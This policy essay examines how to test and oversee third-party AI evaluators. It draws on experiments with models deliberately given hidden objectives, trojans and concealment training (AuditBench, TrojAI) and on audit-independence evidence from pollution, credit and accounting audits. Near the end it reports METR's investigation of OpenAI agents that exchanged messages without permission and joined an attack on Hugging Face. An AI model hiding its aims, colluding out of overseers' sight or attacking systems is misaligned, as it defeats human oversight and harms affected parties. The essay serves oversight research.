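In the overall statistical analysis, which covered both collections, temperature was the only one of these settings with a significant effect, and only on one model. That model is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the recommendations at the end of the paper. Removing one of the models' main tools had no significant effect, partly because the models found workarounds, such as running Python programs from the command line when they no longer had a separate Python tool.

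These small effects do not necessarily contradict the large ones from 2024, because the teams tried only a few mild changes and their estimates had wide margins of error. Both exercises are consistent with the view that a setting can matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another. An organiser therefore cannot know in advance which settings to fix. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before a full evaluation.

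The results for token limits show why the range of settings matters. Neither model gained much from a budget above 1 million tokens, but by 150,000 tokens the models had barely reached a 5% success rate on Cybench, compared with about 8% and 11% in longer runs with the standard prompt. An evaluator who stopped there to save money would have missed much of what the models could do. Seah and colleagues also warn that more capable models may make better use of large budgets, so a limit that was high enough in this exercise could be too low for newer models.

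Some failures came from the test itself. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle's instructions referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. If every evaluator used that puzzle without checking it, their results could agree closely and all be too low.

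The network designed these exercises to improve testing methods rather than to estimate reproducibility as ISO 5725 defines it. A full reproducibility study commonly involves eight to 15 laboratories, which each repeat their measurements under one written procedure. In the first exercise, three institutes made some of their own choices. In the second, Singapore ran most of the tests, and in the third, the teams divided the settings among themselves. An organiser who wants to fail AI evaluators for inaccurate scores would still need to learn how much competent evaluators differ when they follow the same instructions.

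### A common core and free exploration

Evaluators would be easier to compare if they agreed on more of the method in advance. In the cybersecurity part of their second exercise, the institutes settled the prompts before they began and spent less time reconciling results than in 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But if every evaluator uses the same tasks, prompts and graders, they will all tend to miss the same things.

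Goldman's point about experts who are not independent also applies to evaluators who share a method. If a standard method has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there may still be a 40% chance that five evaluators using it all miss that ability. Five independent methods would all miss it only about 8% of the time, even if each missed it 60% of the time. Low variance between laboratories is therefore not enough to show that a method is good.

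The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published guidance in July 2026 titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare models. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. To avoid inflating the score, evaluators should refine their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from a separate set. They should also record every setting they tried, including those they abandoned.

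NAAIMES also advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes like those in the GSM8K test. But an evaluator who looks for errors only when a result is surprising will miss errors that move results closer to the developer's scores. Over time, outside evaluations could drift towards developers' own scores for reasons unrelated to the models. Evaluators could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of unsurprising results just as carefully.

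A comparison can combine a common core of tests with free exploration. Each evaluator might spend one week running shared tasks under a fixed procedure and three weeks attacking the model in its own way. The core would show whether the evaluator's work is comparable with everyone else's, and the exploration would let it find problems that the core omits. A relying party should treat an outlying score on the core as a sign of a mistake or an unclear instruction. But if only one evaluator finds a dangerous behaviour while exploring, the others should try to reproduce it from that evaluator's records before anyone dismisses it, because reproducing a flaw is usually much easier than discovering it.

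The core tests need some protection because developers can train a model on tasks they have seen, a problem that does not arise with water samples. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Open-ended exploration may also need protection, since a client can compare prices for it less easily than for a fixed list of tests and may cut it first.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked frontier developers to bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them report how their conclusions differ. Such reports would be more useful if the evaluators also ran some identical tests, because readers could then tell whether the evaluators had found different things or only measured the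 same thing differently.

A buyer can use the same approach on a small scale. If a hospital receives two conflicting reports on its triage assistant, it can ask both evaluators to run the same 200 cases on the same version, with the same settings and scoring rules. If the assistant ranks about 90% of cases correctly, the two scores will rarely differ by more than 6 percentage points by chance. Close agreement would suggest that the original conflict came from the evaluators' methods. A larger gap would suggest that one of them made a mistake or that they read an instruction differently, and the hospital could ask them to compare their logs case by case to find the cause.

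## Building a proficiency test for AI evaluators

To find out which flaws evaluators miss, an organiser needs models whose flaws it already knows, which it can make by training a flaw into an ordinary model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposed proficiency tests for AI evaluators, run under ISO/IEC 17043 and hidden among routine work where feasible. It added that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet. Researchers have already built many of the parts for such tests, but mostly to study auditing tools rather than to choose auditors.

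### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study. In the best-known experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim when questioned (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Four teams investigated the model without knowing this aim, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Their techniques included one that breaks a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it concerns one flaw in one model, and the same teams cannot repeat the exercise now that they know the answer.

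AI agents can repeat the test because each run starts fresh. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent, which found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models with 14 different flaws. Some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, others subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others invent citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted each flaw by training some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again by two methods, which gave four versions of each flaw.

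An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had a budget of 25,000 tokens, after which it made ten guesses about the flaw. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools the agent had | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
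| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In other cases the agent had a useful tool but seldom used it.

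AuditBench compares tools using the same investigator, whereas a proficiency test would compare investigators under the same conditions. AuditBench's scoring would also need to change, because all 56 of its models are flawed and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An evaluator could therefore score well by suspecting every model of many different flaws.

A much larger programme, TrojAI, did include clean models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran it to detect "trojans", which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams submitted detection software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on withheld models, using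 its own computers with no network connection. False alarms were a major problem throughout, because detectors often flagged models that were simply badly trained.

TrojAI tested software rather than firms, and most of its models were small by today's standards. But it shows that a public body can make flawed and clean models in bulk and keep the test items secret.

NIST also helps run an entry test for laboratories that check encryption products for the American and Canadian governments. NIST's accreditation handbook (2022) describes a written exam, questioning during a site visit, and a "proficiency artifact", a sample item that the laboratory must test to show it can apply the required methods. NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP* requires laboratories that test complete encryption modules to pass the artifact test before assessors will schedule their first visit.

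The checks continue after a laboratory qualifies. Government reviewers examine its reports on real products and give it penalty points for mistakes, including up to five for a security flaw in a product, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). If a laboratory collects 12 points in two years, the reviewers recommend suspending it. AI evaluation could also combine an entry test with continuing review, although AI evaluators mostly lack the kind of detailed standard that encryption laboratories test against.

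### Which laboratory requirements AI can meet

An organiser that sends out flawed models would have some advantages over one that sends out water samples, but it would also face additional problems.

| Requirement | Can models with planted flaws meet it? |
|---|---|
| All participants get identical items | Yes, because copies of a model are exactly the same |
| Items do not change before the deadline | Yes, if the organiser also fixes the settings and surrounding software |
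| The organiser knows the right answer | Partly, because the planted flaw may be weak and the model may have others |
| Items resemble ordinary work | Doubtful, because planted flaws may be easier or stranger than natural ones |
| Items stay secret | Only with strict controls, because files are easy to copy and answers easy to pass on |
| There are enough participants | Enough to score each one, but too few to rank them reliably |
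| Everyone works under the same conditions | Only if the organiser provides the access and sets the budget |

Homogeneity is easy to check when the test item is an AI model. The organiser of the water test has to measure bottles to show that they are alike, but a computer can confirm in moments that two copies of a model are identical. No evaluator could then blame a failure on a bad copy, as the firearms examiners could blame theirs on badly marked bullets.

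If a planted flaw barely shows, an evaluator that finds nothing wrong may be right. An organiser should therefore confirm that the flaw appears in the altered model and not in an unaltered copy. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, selected seven of the smaller AuditBench models by how clearly each one showed its flaw, using criteria they had set in advance. TrojAI's test team set aside 28,235 models that were either surplus or not accurate enough to use, which gives some idea of how many models an organiser may have to make.

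Evaluators may also find real flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults, so an agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it. Marking it as a false alarm would be even worse. The organiser could ask for the prompts that reveal the problem, try them on the unaltered copy of the model, and have independent experts judge any findings it did not expect.

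Making the planted flaws realistic is harder. Organisers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, often only on examples of that flaw. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models and found traces of the added training in the models' internal activity. They judged these traces stronger than those realistic training would leave. An evaluator could therefore pass the test by detecting the fine-tuning, without being able to find natural flaws.

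Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easy it is to detect. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food or for mentioning submarines. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to detect from internal activity in some models than in others. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. The models had only about a billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so the pattern could differ in large models.

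An organiser can decide how many evaluators pass by choosing how to plant the flaws. On the easiest type of AuditBench model, the agent with the best tool found the flaw in 86.6% of runs. At that rate, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least 16 of 20 flaws. On the hardest type, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool helped much, so it would have practically no chance of finding 16. To keep scores comparable from year to year, the organiser needs to plant flaws with the same mix of methods each time and test the items on several auditors beforehand.

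The organiser can also screen out models whose planted flaws are obviously artificial. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes training a classifier to tell the altered model's written reasoning on ordinary questions from the original's. If the classifier is right no more than 50% of the time, the alteration has left no obvious trace in that reasoning. The flaw itself may still be unnatural, so the organiser should also include some flaws that arose by accident.

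Kane and colleagues provide some evidence that skill with planted flaws carries over to natural ones. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small share of the parameters. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form picked it up faster than models that did not. The method worked on planted flaws and on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with a natural tendency to claim to have run code when it has not. Training only 5% of the adjustable parameters brought that behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training all of them, while two behaviours that the model was not known to have did not appear. They did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still uncertain.

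The same research shows that a test can easily confuse an evaluator's skill with its access to the model. Before trying their own method, Kane and colleagues used ten standard techniques to provoke five flawed models and their five clean counterparts, and could not tell the flawed models from the clean ones. An evaluator with only a chat window might fail on these models however skilled it was, while one allowed to fine-tune them might succeed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that, in practice, developers decide who gets access and in what form. A firm's record may therefore partly reflect how well it gets on with developers.

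### How many models a test needs

With five flawed models and a pass mark of four, an evaluator that finds 90% of flaws passes 92% of the time, but one that finds only 60% still passes 34% of the time. With 20 models and a pass mark of 16, the same percentage, the test separates the two much better.

| Share of flaws the evaluator usually finds | Chance of finding at least 4 of 5 | Chance of finding at least 16 of 20 |
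|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 60% | 34% | 5% |

Even 20 models give only a rough estimate of skill. An evaluator that finds the flaw in 18 of them scores 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Rankings are even less reliable. If two evaluators both find 80% of flaws in the long run, their results on 20 models will differ by three or more flaws about a third of the time. With perhaps a dozen firms taking part, a ranking would mostly reflect luck, so the organiser should publish broad bands instead.

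These calculations assume that an evaluator's chance of finding one flaw doesn't depend on whether it found another. That probably doesn't hold if the organiser planted several flaws in the same way. Suppose the organiser uses each of four methods to plant flaws in five models, and results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.3. The 20 models then provide about as much information as nine independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3)). The organiser therefore learns more by varying the flaws and methods than by adding near-copies of models it already has.

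The test needs a separate pass mark for clean models. Otherwise, a firm could pass by calling every model dangerous, and its warnings would not help a hospital decide what to buy. Suppose the test includes ten clean models and allows up to two false alarms. An evaluator that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would pass this part 93% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 40% would pass 17% of the time.

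### A possible scheme

An organiser could send each evaluator five models every three months for 18 months, for a total of 20 flawed models and ten clean ones. Evaluators would not know how many models in each batch were flawed. For each model, an evaluator would submit one main finding rather than a list of guesses, state its confidence, and include prompts that reproduce any flaw it reports. To pass, it would have to find at least 16 of the 20 flaws and raise no more than two false alarms.

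Spreading the test out would keep the workload manageable. If each model took two working days, the evaluator would spend ten days a quarter on the test. But the final score would combine work from different periods, and staff and tools might change over that time. The organiser should therefore record who did the work and which tools they used, and the people who do the firm's ordinary audits should take the test.

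All evaluators would work on the organiser's computers, with the same access, hours and computing budget. The budget matters because Bricken and colleagues tripled the success rate by pooling many attempts. Evaluators could bring their own software, because choosing good tools is part of the skill. The organiser could offer some models with chat access only and others with access to their internal workings, and report the scores separately. A buyer whose vendor will allow only chat access would then know which score to use.

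Keeping the models on the organiser's computers, as in TrojAI, would also make them harder to leak. Participants could still talk to one another, so they should all examine a batch at the same time, and the organiser should never use it again for scoring. It could publish retired models so that outsiders could check its answers and new firms could practise. AuditBench's models are already public, so they are suitable for practice but not for a test. Natural flaws are harder to keep secret responsibly, because an organiser that discovers a dangerous fault in a model people are using should tell the developer at once, even if that spoils a test item.

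A few items should be blind. For example, the vendor of the hospital's triage assistant could send its usual evaluator a version that the organiser had altered to rank strokes too low. The vendor would have to keep this version away from patients. Because the vendor would know about the test, the organiser should choose the flaw and mark the report.

The organiser should also report results by type of risk. Kalkar and colleagues argue that approval should cover particular categories of work, so that a firm qualified to assess classroom tutors does not automatically qualify to assess cyberattack capabilities. But dividing 20 flaws among four types of risk leaves five for each, which brings back the problem of small samples. If passing required finding at least four of the five flaws in every type, an evaluator that finds 90% of flaws would pass only 71% of the time. Until it has more results,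 the organiser could publish the counts for each type without a separate pass mark. For biological risks, it would probably have to plant harmless substitutes, since nobody should train a model to give real help with weapons just to make a test item.

Finally, the organiser should not sell audits. If it did, it would be grading its competitors and could design the test around its own methods. Kalkar and colleagues similarly recommend that the body that approves auditors conduct no evaluations itself.

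### Skills that planted flaws do not measure

An AI auditor may also have to judge a company's governance. A model file alone can't test this skill, because it includes no managers to interview and no board committee that might be ignoring warnings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors with deep expertise in governance and security as well as in evaluation and safety. An organiser could test part of this by inventing a company's records and planting a mismatch for the auditor to find, such as thousands of claimed physician reviews with almost no physician hours on the payroll. But a written exercise can hardly measure the experience needed to judge whether a real company's executives will act on a warning.

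The test is also limited to flaws that its designers can imagine. An evaluator might find every flaw of a known kind and still miss a new kind. This risk is greater if the organiser and the evaluators learned from the same research. Including natural flaws and giving credit for unexpected discoveries would help a little, but the organiser still cannot count the flaws that nobody found.

An ordinary proficiency test also does not show whether an evaluator will report bad news to a paying client. Blind items provide some evidence, since the evaluator believes the client is real and the organiser can see whether the flaw appears in the final report. But a vendor secretly helping the organiser has no reason to press for a softer conclusion, as a real client might.

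### Retesting AI auditors

Evaluators increasingly use AI agents to do the auditing, and the score an agent gives may depend on which model runs it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to have one model investigate whether another would cheat on impossible coding tasks. Other models then graded the behaviour from 1 to 10. With standard instructions and Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the two models under investigation averaged 4.8 and 3.9. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the same two models scored close to the minimum, so an institution relying on the audit could have reached the opposite conclusion about them.

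The information given to the auditor also affected the scores. When Slater and colleagues gave it a real collection of code to draw on, which other researchers had found makes audits more realistic, Grok's score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they instead supplied records of how the model under investigation had behaved on a related test, scores rose for every pair of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Supplying only a summary of the related test produced most of the same increase. The effects were not consistent for the other two behaviours they studied. None of the models had planted flaws, so the experiment can't show which scores are right.

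An auditing agent can also stop working for reasons unrelated to skill. In audits of whether models obey harmful instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked some of the work as a possible cybersecurity risk. An evaluator that relies on another company's model could suddenly lose part of its ability if that company tightened its safeguards.

A change of model should therefore lead to a new test. NIST lists the loss of key technical staff as grounds for suspending an encryption laboratory, and replacing an auditing agent's model is a similar change. NIST's human testers normally retake their exam every four years, or sooner if the standard changes, but an AI agent may run on several models in that time. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or background information should also lead to at least a shorter test, because Slater and colleagues found that these can matter as much as the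 model.

Retesting an agent costs much less than retesting a team of people. The organiser can run the old and new versions on the same secret models, as long as neither version has kept records of them and the company supplying the agent's model cannot train on them. With 20 flawed models and 16 runs on each, chance alone would rarely make two equally good versions differ by more than about 8 percentage points. A larger drop would be a reason to withdraw the pass until the evaluator fixes the agent. The evaluator's reports should name the version that passed, so a hospital can check that this version examined its triage assistant.

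## Who appoints, pays and re-checks the auditor

An evaluator that passes every proficiency test may still soften its report if the client could hire someone else next year. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. The best evidence on what happens when companies lose these powers comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

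### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996 because the state's own inspections had failed to enforce the limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

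Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audit system produced unreliable information, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

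The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
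- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To calculate the bonus, the researchers scored each pollutant as follows:

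(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

If an auditor reported 120 milligrams of particulates, the back-check found 180 and the standard deviation was 100, the score would be −0.6. The researchers averaged the scores for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. Honest errors in both directions tend to cancel out in such an index, but consistent under-reporting does not. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

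Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' particulate readings that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
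| Excess of readings that auditors reported as compliant over those that back-checks found compliant, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters for the audit and switched them off afterwards. But this would not explain why so many readings landed just below the limit, or why the groups differed, since plants in both groups knew their audit dates.

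Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the reformed system, so the reform did more than attract honest firms. This suggests that choosing a good auditor is not enough, because the regulator could not have used a list of trustworthy firms to tell which of their reports to believe.

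More accurate reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

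The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. An accurate AI audit may likewise change little unless a regulator, buyer or insurer is ready to act on it.

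### What the experiment could not separate

Each plant in the reformed system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much any one of them would achieve alone. The sample was too small to test them separately.

Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more candid, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy. Under the old system, where auditors did not expect back-checks, those who had recently had a client back-checked then reported more accurately at other plants.

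Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can go on inventing readings. If the regulator adds back-checks but lets factories choose their auditors, auditors can still win business through a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, so a government that copies only the cheapest part should not expect the same results.

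The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated the gross cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's approval, which took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the experiment, reports that the regulator had still not introduced the on-site back-checks. Officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

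Gujarat therefore adopted a version that the experiment never tested. Without back-checks, a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor for a good report, and the regulator would struggle to find out. An official who reads a report can spot missing pages or odd numbers, but a competent forger would avoid both.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but had not changed their rules by 2019. The national government introduced its own audit rules in 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects to auditors at random and ban auditors from projects to which they have financial, family or past consulting ties. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies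 may also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules do not address the conflict of interest this payment can create. The regulators who receive the audit reports are also short of staff. At state pollution boards, 5,671 of 11,562 posts were vacant.

### Who pays for credit ratings and factory audits

Credit ratings provide a rare historical comparison because the agencies changed who paid them. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

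S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was of lower quality. This pattern makes it less likely that S&P simply changed its methods in 1974. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because S&P could have been too strict before.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, had ratings that were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. Who pays an agency therefore matters, but its skill and methods can matter more.

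Another problem with making users pay for a report is that those who don't pay can often use it too. Suppose an evaluation of a triage assistant costs $300,000 and is worth $10,000 to each of 200 hospitals. It would be worth $2 million in total, but no hospital would buy it alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to buy it and share the result. In *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley found in a theoretical model that having investors pay for ratings works well only if they can overcome this problem. Having issuers pay can also work well, but only if they have to disclose their ratings. This supports requiring AI developers to publish every assessment they commission, whoever pays for it.

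The largest dataset comes from factories that supply multinational companies. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training.

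These comparisons do not prove that payment biased the auditors. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the earlier ones. Short and colleagues had no back-checks to settle the question. However, the results agree with those from Gujarat, and audits of working conditions can miss lethal faults. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

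### Whether reputation is enough

The usual defence of client-paid auditing is that an auditor's main asset is its reputation. A firm that signs a false report for one client risks losing all the others, so it has good reason to be honest even if the client pays. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupt market. They also expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, since each has more to lose, but they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

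Reputation deters false reports only if they are likely enough to be exposed, so it works best when combined with re-checking. Suppose a falsely lenient report would earn an AI auditor $500,000 in profit from future contracts, while exposure would cost it $5 million. The auditor would gain on average if the chance of exposure were below 10%. If the model's faults are rare and hard to trace, the chance might be 2%, for an expected loss of only $100,000. If an independent body re-checked a random 20% of reports and reliably caught false ones, the expected loss would rise to at least $1 million, twice what the auditor would gain.

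The prospect of repeat business can also encourage either accuracy or leniency, depending on who awards the next contract. Buyers and regulators will favour auditors whose past reports proved accurate, while the audited company may favour those whose reports caused it the least trouble.

### How the United States re-checks financial auditors

Companies with shares on American stock markets still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has checked the auditors' work. The PCAOB is a private non-profit that registers and inspects audit firms, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget.

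Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It mostly chooses to review audits that seem likely to contain mistakes, for instance because the company's accounts depend on difficult estimates, and adds some at random. The audit firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors question the audit team and read its file, usually concentrating on the riskiest parts of the audit.

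The most serious findings concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB reported such failures in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

An auditor can have too little evidence for accounts that are correct, so these rates do not mean that two in five companies published false accounts. The PCAOB also looks for audits that are likely to have problems, so the rates do not describe the average audit. Suppose 20 of 100 audits are risky and 60% of those are deficient, compared with 15% of the other 80. The true rate is 24%, but inspectors who choose 15 risky audits and five ordinary ones should expect to find a rate of about 49%. A change in the rate from one year to the next may also reflect a change in which audits the inspectors chose.

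PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's records, whereas in Gujarat's back-checks, engineering colleges took new measurements at the factory. Reviewing records can reveal that an auditor skipped a step, but it is less likely to expose invented evidence. The PCAOB also keeps any criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

The PCAOB's political position is less secure than its long record suggests. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision. People who want to regulate AI auditors still use the PCAOB as a model.

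### What OpenAI controlled in METR's investigation

AI has no equivalent of the PCAOB or Gujarat's random assignment. Developers usually choose their evaluators and negotiate a separate contract with each. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders rarely see the terms, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

METR published many of the terms of its investigation into how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, so the case is an unusually well-documented example. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

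METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed the credits because the evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files, along with some 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. OpenAI also limited how fast METR could use the credits, raising the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits.

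Credits are a weaker conflict of interest than a fee of the same size, since METR could not use them to pay salaries. But they gave OpenAI control over something the investigation needed. They also tied METR to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis, although copies of the same model were among the agents under investigation. METR warns that the model made errors that METR's staff did not notice for some time, and that the model's biases probably influenced their impressions. With its own budget, METR could have used a competitor's model to repeat part of the analysis, if OpenAI had allowed the records to leave its systems.

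OpenAI also chose the period the report covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A reader could easily mistake the report for a verdict on OpenAI's safety, which METR did not try to give.

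Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR attached a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. This statement is a useful safeguard because readers who cannot see the missing passages at least know whether the investigators objected.

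METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

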